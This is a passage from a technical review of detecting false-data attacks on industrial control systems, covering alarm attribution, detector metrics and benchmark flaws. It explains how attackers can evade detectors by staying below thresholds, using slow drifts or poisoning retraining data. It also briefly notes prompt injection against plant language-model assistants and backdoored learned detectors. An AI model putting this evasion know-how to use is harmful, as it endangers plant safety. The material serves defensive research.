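| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% |
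| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) network | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM network | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% |

Even with the best detector, the manipulated signal was missing from a list of ten in 28% of cases. The first two detectors did worst, probably because they do not account for the links between signals. When a plant reacts to a false reading, other signals change too, and these detectors often flag those instead.

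The timing of the alarm matters. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor caused the plant to shut down its reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's residual was too small to trigger an alarm, and the GRU network did not raise one until more than 100 seconds later, when many other signals had drifted from their expected values. An early alarm has the opposite problem, because the networks use the last 50 time steps as input and most of those steps are still normal soon after an attack begins.

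To measure this, Fung and colleagues divided the manipulated signal's position in the ranking by the number of signals and averaged the result over all manipulations. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and lower is better. On the convolutional network, LEMNA, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, scored 0.388 when the alarm came within the first 50 time steps, 0.122 when it came in the next 50 and 0.096 when it came later. The earliest alarms, which made up about half of the total, leave the most time to prevent damage but had the least reliable attributions.

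If the input began exactly when the manipulation did, LEMNA's score over all detected manipulations improved from 0.246 to 0.112. Operators don't know this starting time while an attack is happening, but investigators may be able to work it out later from the historian. LEMNA did about as well on manipulations that the network had missed (0.106). Attribution may therefore be more useful for investigating an incident than for responding to it, as long as the attacker hasn't altered the historian.

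The attack's location also affects the result. These are the scores for the convolutional network with the input starting at the right time:

| Attribution method | Sensor | Continuously adjustable actuator | Actuator with a few fixed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of residual | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

On a plant with 51 signals, a score of 0.291 means a manipulated on/off valve ranks about 15th. Fung and colleagues think it ranks this low because the attribution methods treat "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale. Manipulating several signals at once also made attribution harder, raising LEMNA's score from 0.070 to 0.252.

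A slow attack can make an attribution method's ranking useless. In five cases on the Tennessee Eastman process, the researchers compared a constant false value with one that gradually reached the same level. The convolutional network took an average of 200 seconds to detect the constant value and 1,232 seconds to detect the slow one. LEMNA's score worsened from 0.117 to 0.551, no better than chance, while the score for simply ranking by residual worsened only from 0.075 to 0.147. Five cases is a small sample, but none of the false values was designed to mislead the attribution method, so an attacker who tried to could probably mislead it more.

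A weighted combination of three methods outperformed each one alone and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers surveyed seven practitioners to find out whether imperfect rankings are still useful. On a scale of 1 to 5, a list of ten signals that omits the responsible signal 20% of the time scored 2.86, and a list of 20 that omits it 10% of the time scored 3.14. A list of all 34 signals scored only 2.43. Most respondents worked in security, engineering or consulting. Only one supervised operators, and those operators controlled unmanned vehicles, so the survey is weak evidence of what control room staff in a plant would want.

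Fung, Zeng and Bauer followed this up with 18 interviews in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025). Practitioners often struggled to diagnose alarms, and they gave limited data and low trust in vendors' technology as reasons for not adopting AI. The researchers recommend pilot projects in which practitioners can try a model and see how it works.

### Estimators, diagnosis, maintenance and learned controllers

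A false input to an estimator changes a value that no sensor measures directly. Suppose a model estimates the chlorine concentration at the tank's outlet as

estimate = dose / flow − 0.4

where 0.4 milligrams per litre is the amount lost on the way. With a dose of 24 milligrams a minute and a flow of 20 litres a minute, the estimate is 0.8 milligrams per litre. If an attacker makes the flow meter report 16 litres, the estimate rises to 1.1. Staff who reduce the dose until the estimate is 0.8 again bring the true concentration down to 0.56. The display then looks perfectly normal, and only a water sample would reveal the error.

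A learned estimator uses a more complicated formula but has the same weakness. The best figures are for a conventional estimator used in power grids, which Liu, Ning and Reiter misled in simulations by falsifying the readings from a small share of the meters.

In fault diagnosis, a false input can make a model name the wrong component or none at all. *Controller Cyber-Attack Detection and Isolation* tests a method that tries to find the attacked part of a control loop by looking for signs of poor control. In one test, the attack changed a valve's degree of closure by 20%. The controller compensated, so control quality did not visibly deteriorate and the method could not detect the attack. In another test, the attack replaced the set point, and symptoms appeared only when the true set point moved away from the false one, about three days (260,000 seconds) into the run.

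The controller's average command to the valve changed in the first test, so a model that predicts the right command for each state of the process might have detected the attack. The researchers therefore propose adding process models. Such a model would still depend on true readings, and a learned one could also contain a backdoor like the one Jean and Kuniyilh built into a fault detector for a power grid.

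False inputs to a maintenance model bring repairs forward or delay them. Suppose a pump's vibration is 3.0 millimetres a second, rises by 0.1 a week and must not exceed 4.5, so the pump has 15 weeks left. If an attacker halves the reported increase, the model receives a reading of 3.55 after 11 weeks and forecasts another 19 weeks, but the true value is 4.1 and only four weeks remain. CISA and ASD's ACSC give a fictional example of a plant that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. With this attack, the warning would not come in time. The agencies also suggest in their guidance checking a maintenance model's predictions for outliers, but here the forecast changes smoothly from week to week, so there may be no outlier to find.

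An attacker can also wear out equipment without falsifying the maintenance data, for example by adding small delays like those Pasikhani and colleagues tested. A maintenance model that counts actuator movements would correctly schedule an earlier replacement, and staff might then treat the extra wear as routine.

A false reading sent to a learned controller directly changes what the plant does. If the reported level is 10 centimetres too low, a controller that holds the reported level at 55 centimetres will hold the true level at 65. Conventional controllers have the same weakness, but engineers can work out in advance how they will respond to any reading. A neural network may respond unexpectedly to combinations of readings absent from its training data, and false readings can produce such combinations. Kravchik and colleagues forced a simulated chemical plant to shut down by falsifying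 a single flow sensor, and a learned controller that relied on that sensor would be exposed to the same kind of attack.

Recall figures for detectors do not measure how often attacks on an estimator or a controller would succeed. The attacker wants to move its output in a particular direction, which may be easier or harder than keeping a detector's residual small.

### Language-model assistants

Researchers have begun to use language models to explain alarms to operators. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) presents a system that learns the normal range of each signal for different actuator states. When a reading falls outside its range, two language-model stages use the statistics and learned rules to suggest a likely cause and steps for checking it. The researchers tested the system on the SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets and report that it detected anomalies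 about as well as comparable methods. They evaluated the explanations qualitatively and did not study attackers who try to mislead the system.

Given a false valve state, a system of this kind would compare the readings with the wrong normal range, and its language model would then explain the resulting anomaly. If the valve is open but reported closed, the rising level looks abnormal, and the explanation may wrongly point to a faulty level sensor. If well written, this explanation could be more convincing than a bare list of scores. The suggested checks would help if they included inspecting the valve itself, but not if they relied on the same false display.

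Text can also mislead AI assistants that read logs or manuals. CISA and ASD's ACSC list prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in text it should only read, among the risks of AI in plants. Even without a hidden instruction, a false log entry saying that the level sensor is under repair could lead an assistant to tell the operator to disregard an alarm, whereas a colleague from the same shift might know that nobody was repairing the sensor. The agencies also warn that language models can invent plausible but false information without any attacker. They give no figures for how often either problem occurs in plants.

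The questions staff ask AI models can also help an attacker. According to Help Net Security, Kaspersky believes that industrial firms are asking public models about problems with their control systems, and predicts that someone will eventually use the accumulated knowledge against them. This prediction fits with the agencies' advice to share as little sensitive data as possible with externally hosted models and to protect network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information in particular.

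### Human oversight and fallback

The agencies' advice comes from voluntary guidance that nine agencies in seven countries published on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). Under the guidance, people are responsible for the plant's physical safety. It also recommends limiting active control by AI when no human is in the loop.

The recommended oversight depends on what the AI does. If it only gives advice, engineers can put its recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If it changes the control logic itself, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or points at which a person must intervene. They urge caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

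Human approval adds little protection if the person relies on the same false readings as the model. The agencies partly address this by recommending that staff learn to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and keep the skills to run equipment by hand. They also recommend that operators ask for explanations of AI output. However, they consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial systems, and the attribution results support that caution.

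The guidance advises operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's performance drops too far. Incident plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI, and staff should log its inputs and outputs. However, a deceived model may appear to perform well, because staff measure its performance with the falsified readings. In the chlorine example, the estimate is exactly on target while the true concentration is too low, so no performance threshold would trigger the switch. Changing to a conventional controller would not help either if it used the same false flow reading.

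## Why is deception hard to tell from normal operation?

Most attacks leave some trace, but staff and detectors have to find it among records that also show the effects of faults, repairs, recipe changes and worn parts. Attacks are also so rare that even a good detector raises far more false alarms than true ones. Some common ways of scoring detectors hide this.

### Normal operation is broad and changes

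SWaT controls the acidity of its water with an acid pump. The PLC starts the pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops it when the pH falls below 6.95. But in normal operation the pH swings well past both limits because the water reacts late, as Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) show in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. In their model, the pH responds 35 time steps after the pump starts and 20 after it stops. A detector has to treat this whole range as normal, so an attacker can move the pH within it without producing an unusual value.

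Operating records contain few examples of normal states other than steady operation. When Blakely divided the history of his sodium test facility into 2,796 periods, 96.4% were steady operation and 3.4% were transitions. None was a start-up or a shutdown, so a detector trained on this history would probably raise an alarm at the first start-up it encountered. Blakely warns that a detector trained only on the most common state will flag the rarer ones. Training it on every state avoids those alarms but makes its model of normal operation less precise.

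Normal operation also drifts. Suppose the pump on the first section's tank wears until it draws off 19 litres a minute instead of 20. The level then rises by 1.05 centimetres a minute with the valve open, not 1. A detector that tolerates this difference in either direction will also miss an attacker who falsifies the level by 0.05 centimetres a minute. Retraining the detector on data from the worn pump would allow a tighter tolerance, but would also give an attacker the chance to poison the new data.

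### Faults, repairs and operators

A worn valve that sticks open produces the same inflow and rising level as one an attacker holds open. In 2017, teams attacked SWaT at a hacking event described in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018). The plant was about two years old, and a few of its motorised valves already failed occasionally. The PLC detected these failures, but the researchers still called for more work on telling attacks from natural failures.

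An attacker can also imitate operators. One of Blakely's nine disturbances consists of small, infrequent set point changes, each of which an operator could plausibly have made. The disturbance doesn't trigger limit alarms because it changes no reading that has a limit.

*Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that staff who mistake an attack for an accident may choose the wrong response. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) notes that recalibration may be the right response to a slowly drifting sensor. Suppose instead that an attacker adds 5 centimetres to a tank's level reading between the sensor and the PLC. A technician measures the tank by hand, finds the difference and adjusts the sensor to read 5 centimetres lower. When the attacker stops, the reported level is 5 centimetres too low, and the error persists without further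 access.

### Few labelled attacks

Engineers could better distinguish deception from normal operation if they had many labelled examples of each, but most labelled attacks were staged by researchers on testbeds, and even those labels have gaps. At the 2017 event, judges recorded only the attacks that achieved their stated aim, so an alarm at any other time could have been false or could have come from a failed attack, and the researchers could not tell which. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) found stretches of the SWaT recording that are labelled as attacks but resemble normal operation.

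Engineers at a plant with no recorded attacks can measure how often their detector raises false alarms, but not how many attacks it would catch. For that, they have to use results from a testbed with different equipment.

### Quiet signals and slow changes

Attacks don't always make the data look more disturbed. Kampourakis and colleagues cut three public recordings into windows of 60 samples and compared attack windows with normal ones. One of their measures is each signal's largest jump between consecutive readings, divided by that signal's standard deviation. They took the 95th percentile across all signals, so that a change in only a few would still show.

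| Recording | Largest jump, normal (median) | Largest jump, attack (median) |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.216 | 0.032 |
| WADI | 0.116 | 0.140 |
| HAI, a testbed that combines real equipment with simulation | 1.732 | 2.150 |

On SWaT, signals varied much less in the attack windows than in the normal ones, often because readings had frozen. On WADI, the difference was slight, and the median rate at which signals changed direction was the same in both kinds of window.

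A detector that looks for sudden changes can rank an attack as less suspicious than normal operation. Blakely tested one that scores how fast each signal is changing, and measured how often it ranked a disturbed sample above a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was about 0.44 for sensors pinned at a fixed value, because noise makes a healthy sensor's readings change more than a pinned sensor's. It was 0.5 for a constant offset, which leaves the differences between readings unchanged. PCA, which compares levels, separated the pinned sensors from normal data perfectly. An attacker who knows which kind of detector a plant uses can choose the falsification it is worst at detecting.

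Slow attacks resemble sensor ageing. In two of Blakely's other disturbances, a sensor drifts and occasionally drops out, or becomes less precise over time. Worn sensors do both without an attacker. If deposits normally make a flow meter read 3% low after a year, and an attacker lowers the reading by another 2% over the same year, the meter looks somewhat dirtier than usual. Slow changes are even harder to detect in short windows of data. Kampourakis and colleagues acknowledge that their 60-sample windows can cut slow degradation into pieces too short to show a trend.

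### A thousand false flags for one attack

A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, or about 1.05 million a year. Suppose the plant suffers one attack a year, which lasts an hour and so covers 120 samples. The detector has a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It then produces

- 120 × 0.5 = 60 true flags
- 1,051,080 × 0.001 ≈ 1,051 false flags

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only 60 of the 1,111 flags, or about 5%, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.006%. At 1%, a rate that sounds respectable in a research paper, only 0.6% of flags would be correct. Blakely calculates that a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29.

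The same detector would look excellent on a benchmark. Attacks make up 12.33% of the SWaT test data and 5.77% of the WADI test data, according to Kim and colleagues, so with the same recall and false-alarm rate, about 99% of its alarms on SWaT and 97% on WADI would be correct.

Staff don't investigate every flagged sample separately. If software joins neighbouring flags into events, the 60 true flags become a single event. How many of the false flags merge depends on whether they are scattered at random or come in bursts. An unusual but harmless state, such as a filter being cleaned, might last for ten minutes and trigger 20 flags in a row.

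| What counts as an alarm | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged sample | 60 | 1,051 | 5% |
| Each event, false flags scattered | 1 | about 1,050 | 0.1% |
| Each event, false flags in bursts of 20 | 1 | about 53 | 2% |
| Two flags in a row, false flags scattered | 1 | about 1 | about 50% |
| Two flags in a row, false flags in bursts of 20 | 1 | about 53 | 2% |

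Grouping flags into events lowers the share of alarms that are correct, because the attack then counts as only one event. If false flags come in bursts, though, grouping also cuts the workload to about one investigation a week. It also raises the detection rate, because the detector found the year's only attack even though it missed half of the attack's samples. Requiring two flags in a row nearly solves the false alarm problem if false flags are scattered, but doesn't help if they come in bursts.

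False alarms are more likely to come in bursts, because the state of a plant changes little in 30 seconds. Both false alarms in Erba and colleagues' live test on WADI lasted ten minutes, although the detector's averaging would have lengthened them. An engineer therefore needs to know how many separate false alarms a detector raises in a month of normal operation, which can't be calculated from the false-alarm rate per sample alone.

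The false-alarm rate per sample can also mislead when detectors produce scores at different intervals. The LSTM network that Blakely tested produces about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores each sample. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the LSTM would raise about one false alarm a week, compared with three a day for the other detector.

### Damage weighed against false alarms

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker do more without being detected. Researchers usually show this trade-off by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate, using the same recorded attacks at every threshold. But an attacker who knows the threshold would adapt to it. In the first tests by Urbina and colleagues, a detector caught every attack on the acid dosing. They then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always stays just below that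 threshold. Recall against this attacker is zero at every threshold, so it can't be used to compare detectors.

Urbina and colleagues therefore compare two other quantities. One is how far an undetected attacker can push a critical variable, such as the pH or the water level, per unit of time. The other is the expected time between false alarms,

E[T] ≈ length of a test without attacks / number of false alarms in it

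One detector is better than another if undetected attackers can do less damage when both detectors have the same time between false alarms. From that time, staff can see directly how often false alarms will interrupt them, however rare attacks are.

The metric shows why it matters whether a detector remembers earlier residuals. A detector without memory raises an alarm when one residual reaches the threshold τ. One with memory keeps a running sum,

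S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + |r(t)| − b)

where r is the residual and b is an allowance for noise, and raises an alarm when S exceeds τ. If the detector forecasts each reading from the last reported one, an attacker can add an error of almost τ at every step against the first detector. Against the second, the attacker can use up τ only once, and after that can add only b per step. After N steps the total error is

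- without memory: Nτ
- with memory: τ + Nb

In the tank, with one reading a minute, a memoryless detector with a threshold of 0.6 centimetres lets the attacker build up an error of 20 centimetres in 34 minutes. A running sum with a threshold of 1.5 and an allowance of 0.2 increases that time to 93 minutes but doesn't prevent the attack.

Urbina and colleagues found the same pattern on a real tank in their testbed. The tank overflowed once the reported level was 0.3 metres below the true level. They computed 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. A detector with memory prevented an overflow at a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes, while one without memory did so only at thresholds so low that it raised a great many false alarms.

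They consider that false alarm rate tolerable, but it amounts to more than eight false alarms a day for a single tank. The estimate is also rough, because the eight-hour test without attacks can have produced only about three at that setting.

Better models of the process also limit the damage. In the acid dosing, a pH below 5 would damage filter membranes and pipes. An undetected attacker could push the pH that low in less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model, but needed more than five minutes when it used the most detailed nonlinear model. No model prevented this indefinitely. On data from a large US water utility, a forecast based on two closely related signals left the attacker less room for undetected manipulation than separate forecasts of each signal, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them.

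The effect of an attack also depends on the controller. In a simulated power grid, when the attacker manipulated an actuator but the sensor readings stayed accurate, a controller that also reacts to accumulated error brought the frequency back to 60 hertz. A false sensor reading caused a lasting error whether or not the controller reacted to accumulated error.

The metric is hard to measure completely in one place because the most reliable count of false alarms comes from real plants, which nobody can attack freely. Simulations allow any attack, but their false alarms are unrealistic. The metric also relies on the assumption that staying below the threshold restricts the attacker, which isn't true of a covert attack.

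A plant can issue warnings of increasing severity instead of relying on a single threshold. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) bases these warnings on a calculation of how close a hidden attack could already have brought the process to an unsafe state. In simulations of the Tennessee Eastman process, the warnings came before a hidden attack could do damage.

### How scoring misleads

Most studies of detectors report an F1 score, calculated from precision P and recall R:

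F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Like precision, F1 depends on how common attacks are. The detector with 50% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.66 when attacks are as common as they are in SWaT, but only 0.10 in the plant with one attack a year.

F1 also depends on the threshold. Suppose a recording has ten samples, of which samples 5 to 8 are under attack:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
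|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack | | | | | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Detector's score | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | | yes | | | | yes | | | | |
| Counted as flagged after point adjustment | | yes | | | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.33. At 0.35, it also flags samples 7 and 8, and F1 rises to 0.75, the highest possible here at any threshold. Many researchers try several thresholds on the labelled test data and report the best result. A plant has no such labels, so it may end up with the threshold that gives 0.33.

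The last row shows point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any sample in it. Precision at a threshold of 0.5 is now 4/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89. At 0.65, the detector flags only sample 6, and its adjusted F1 is 1.00. A worked example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) shows a similar increase, from 0.32 to 0.85.

A reasonable argument for the adjustment is that one alarm may be enough for an operator to examine the period around it and find the rest of the attack. But the adjustment multiplies correct flags and leaves false ones unchanged, so a detector can score well by chance. Suppose a detector flags 1% of SWaT samples at random, and each attack lasts ten minutes with one reading a second. The detector has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰) of flagging a given attack at least once. After adjustment, its precision is about 93%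 and its F1 about 0.96.

Kim and colleagues found that random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969 on the SWaT recordings and 0.965 on the WADI recordings. Without adjustment, they reached 0.216 and 0.109, about what a detector would get by flagging every sample. An adjusted F1 of 0.95 on these recordings is therefore no evidence that a detector works.

Researchers have proposed several repairs, many of them collected in *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023):

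- **Precision before adjustment.** The random detector's precision on SWaT falls back to 12% and its F1 to 0.22. In the ten-sample example at a threshold of 0.5, F1 is 0.67.
- **A minimum share.** Kim and colleagues adjust only if the detector flags at least K% of an attack. In the example it flags 25%, so it gets no extra credit at a K of 50. Varying K from 0 to 100 and taking the area under the resulting curve avoids having to choose one value.
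- **A time limit.** An attack counts as detected only if a flag comes within its first k samples. Otherwise the whole attack counts as missed, including any samples flagged later.
- **Credit from the first flag onwards.** In the example, the detector gets credit for samples 6 to 8 but not for sample 5, which rewards early detection.

The time limit probably suits a plant best, because engineers can derive it from the process. In the water tank, an alarm has to come within twenty minutes after the level passes 80 centimetres. But these measures can also produce odd results. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives an example in which a version of F1 for time series gives a score of zero to a flag one sample before the labelled anomaly, although staff would find such an alarm useful.

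*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports a point-adjusted F1, but acknowledges that this score can overestimate performance and also reports the plain F1 and the area under the curve for all values of K.

A single score also doesn't show which attacks a detector misses. Kampourakis and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate attack windows from normal ones on SWaT, with an average F1 of 85% across the classes. When the task also included classifying the type of change, such as a drift or a spike, the average fell to 38%. They warn that part of the drop comes from the harder task, and their own software assigned the labels. The type of change still matters to operators, because a valve that slams shut may require an immediate shutdown, while a drifting sensor may not.

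### Attack or fault?

When an attack produces the same readings as a fault or a normal run, operators can't use those readings to tell them apart. Process data can help when an accident is unlikely, for example when six sensors connected to one PLC begin to drift in the same minute. Even then, a failing power supply or input card could be the cause.

Most evidence of intent is found outside the physical process. To falsify a value over the network, an intruder first has to get into the industrial network and find out what equipment is there. *Cyber-attack TTP analysis for EPES systems* (2023), a study of attacks on energy systems, concludes that telling a malicious act from an unintentional one requires indicators from these earlier steps. For example, a valve that opens unexpectedly could be an accident or an attack, but an attack is more likely if an unknown computer read the PLC's memory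 the night before.

Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine log entries with physical measurements to tell faults from attacks in small energy sources such as solar installations, in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*. They map how the variables in the control software depend on physical quantities, remove irrelevant links, and use patterns drawn from expert knowledge to connect the log entries with the measurements. They tested this on five cases, including false data injection, system faults and attacks on a computer's memory. Five cases can show that the method works in principle, but not how often it would be right. An analyst also still has to do part of the work.

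Comparing two sources of data also helps when the attacker has falsified only one. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) constructs test attacks of this kind from normal SWaT recordings. In two of its four scenarios, the supervisory records look harmless while the control network records still contain the attack values. A detector that reads only the historian cannot detect these attacks, but comparing the two sets of records reveals a contradiction that a worn valve would not cause.

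The evidence that combined data improve detection, such as the 2022 study mentioned in the section on timing, is stronger than the evidence that they separate attacks from faults. A detector can catch more attacks and still mistake a broken pump for one.

Network evidence has gaps. An attacker with a stolen operator account sends commands that look legitimate, and someone who tampers with a sensor by hand generates no network traffic. Innocent activity, such as a contractor connecting a laptop on the day a pump fails, can also look suspicious.

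## Do benchmark results hold in a real plant?

Researchers test most detectors on recordings from three testbeds (SWaT, WADI and HAI) or on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process. In two studies from 2026, detectors scored lower on real equipment than on the simulator. The drop varied so much between detectors and between disturbances that a benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well a detector will work in any particular plant.

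### The four benchmarks

| Benchmark | What it is | Signals | Training samples | Test samples | Attacks | Test data under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Small water treatment plant with six stages | 51 | 495,000 | 449,920 | 36 | 12.1% |
| WADI | Scaled-down city water network | 123 | 784,542 | 172,800 | 15 | 5.8% |
| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water treatment equipment, linked to simulated power generation | 86 | 896,400 | 284,400 | 50 | 4.0% |
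| Tennessee Eastman | Simulated chemical plant | 53 | Any number | Any number | None, but 28 faults | Set by the researcher |

The sizes of the three recordings come from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis*. Other papers give slightly different sizes, and a benchmark's name doesn't always identify which version of the data was used. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026), for example, uses a version of HAI with only 59 signals.

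SWaT and WADI aren't independent. WADI takes in part of the water that SWaT purifies, according to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), and one institute in Singapore publishes both recordings. Good results on both therefore come from a single site. The same evaluation treats WADI's 15 attacks as 14 events and has labels for the cause of only 12.

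Papers usually describe WADI as 14 days of normal operation followed by two days with attacks. One reading a second for 14 days would produce about 1.2 million samples. *Two-phase Dual COPOD Method for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control System* (2023) used 784,568 samples, about nine days' worth, from 69 sensors and 54 actuators.

The Tennessee Eastman process comes with simulated faults but no attacks, so researchers who study attacks on it have to add them. Newer simulations also cover several modes of operation. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another.

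### Flaws in the recordings

In both the SWaT and WADI datasets, normal operation differs between the training data and the test data. *DAICS* (2020) reports that a water conductivity sensor in SWaT reads between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data and between 168 and 267 in the test data. A detector that has learned the first range may raise an alarm at 200, although nobody is attacking the plant.

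In *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai measured how much each signal shifted between the training data and the test data. For each possible value of a signal, they calculated the share of readings below it in each dataset, then took the largest difference between the two shares. For example, if 80% of the test readings but none of the training readings were below 251, the difference would be at least 0.8. The readings from the first tank's level sensor hardly shifted, but many other signals differed greatly.

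One proposed remedy is to compare the training and test data and leave out the signals that shift between them. That makes the benchmark easier than a plant, where an engineer can't know which sensors will drift next month. Researchers are still working on how to handle the shift. *CANDI* (2026) adapts a detector to new data as it runs and includes SWaT among its test cases.

Some signals are unusable as recorded. In SWaT, seven of the 51 signals never change, so Ozbek and colleagues removed them. In WADI, one signal stays at zero throughout the normal recording, and someone recalibrated another between the normal and attack recordings. When *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* rescaled the WADI signals by their normal variation, some values became physically impossible, so the study capped all values at ten standard deviations. A detector without such a limit could score well on WADI by reacting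 to the recalibration.

Some attacks are obvious from a single sensor. For example, a fixed alarm limit would catch the extreme level reading that Kravchik and Shabtai could not hide by poisoning, so detecting that attack doesn't show that a neural network is worth using.

### Which attacks do the recordings contain?

Kampourakis and colleagues compared how signals moved in normal and attack windows on the three testbeds. Their drift score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the window, multiplied by a measure of how well the line fits. The reversal score is the share of readings at which a signal changes direction. The repetition score is high if the signal resembles itself 5 to 30 samples earlier. The table gives median scores for normal windows, then for attack windows.

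| Score | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.003, 0.001 | 0.004, 0.005 | 0.023, 0.059 |
| Reversals | 0.363, 0.454 | 0.119, 0.119 | 0.644, 0.631 |
| Repetition | 0.906, 0.795 | 0.938, 0.938 | 0.945, 0.948 |

Drift more than doubles during attacks on HAI but falls during attacks on SWaT. A detector that looks for drifting signals would therefore do better on HAI, and someone who tested it only on SWaT might discard it. The paper describes WADI as dominated by repetition, but WADI is just as repetitive in normal operation, so the repetition is more a feature of the plant than of the attacks. Comparisons between plants are also rough because every window contains 60 samples, regardless of how quickly the process changes.

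Thirty-six attacks are few for a plant with 51 signals. Engineers designed them by hand, which took a thorough understanding of the process, and some had little or no effect. In *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used software to generate 117,960 attack patterns from the same recording. Each pattern combines a condition, such as the states of several valves and pumps, with a change for the attacker to make.

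Comparing the 36 attacks in the standard recording with the 117,960 patterns the software generated exaggerates the gap in coverage. The software used 15 signals, each reduced to two states. If a pattern can also omit a signal, there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible combinations, so a few ideas can produce many patterns. Of the first 15 patterns that Umer and colleagues list from their plant tests, three described what the plant was already doing and one had no visible effect. The other eleven disturbed the process, which shows that the standard recording leaves out attacks that work.

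### Attacks that a detector has never seen

A further problem is that researchers often train detectors on labelled attacks and then test them on the same kinds of attack. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) measured how detectors perform on kinds of attack left out of training. They used 274,628 network messages from a gas pipeline testbed, about 22% of them from 35 types of attack in seven categories. They trained three classifiers (a random forest, which combines many decision trees; a support vector machine; and an LSTM network), leaving out one category at a time.

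When forged commands that change the state of equipment were left out of training, the LSTM's recall on them fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. When forged commands that change control parameters were left out, the random forest's recall on them fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. Precision hardly changed, so checking only for false alarms would not have revealed the drop in recall.

Some unfamiliar attacks remained easy to detect. The random forest and the LSTM still caught nearly all messages with unusual instruction codes, probably because another attack category in the training data also used unusual codes. The random forest also detected about 55% of one category of false pressure readings, whether it had trained on every other category or only on the other category of false readings, so the remaining categories added almost nothing.

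Some pressure attacks are much harder than others to detect when a classifier hasn't trained on them. Three types of attack send random pressure values. Two include absurd values, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, and the classifiers detected these attacks without having trained on them. The third sends mostly plausible values, such as 7.52, and recall on it dropped sharply when it was missing from training. A random forest trained on the plausible values also caught many of the absurd ones, but training on the absurd values didn't help it detect the plausible ones.

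Kus and colleagues tested only three classifiers, on a pipeline with one pressure sensor and two actuators. They asked the developers of four other detectors for their software but didn't get it, and when they tried to rebuild those detectors, they couldn't reproduce the published results. Their finding about the three classifiers doesn't apply directly to detectors trained only on normal data, which have no attack types to memorise. But it is a good reason to distrust a recall of 99% if the test attacks resemble the training attacks.

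### Thirty methods on a distillation plant

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 methods, 26 neural and four simpler, on the simulator and on recordings from a real distillation plant, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The plant is small, with 34 sensors and actuators and a capacity of five tonnes a year, and ran with three mixtures. The recordings come from a collection that *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) describes. They contain faults such as clogging, overheating and operating errors, some of which the researchers caused deliberately, but no attacks.

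The 30 methods had an average F1 of 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real plant, where no method exceeded 0.718 on any mixture.

| Mixture | Average F1, all methods | Best simple method | Best neural method | Share of test data with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.428 | 0.433 | 0.531 | 25% |
| Butanol and water | 0.538 | 0.588 | 0.624 | 41% |
| Oxymethylene ethers | 0.629 | 0.666 | 0.718 | 36% |

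These scores are even weaker than they look, because faults make up much of the test data. A detector that flagged every sample would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of faults. Its ordinary F1 would be 0.40 for water, 0.58 for butanol and 0.53 for the ethers, not far from the averages in the table. The comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that measures how well flagged periods overlap with labelled ones and penalises a flagged period for covering several faults.

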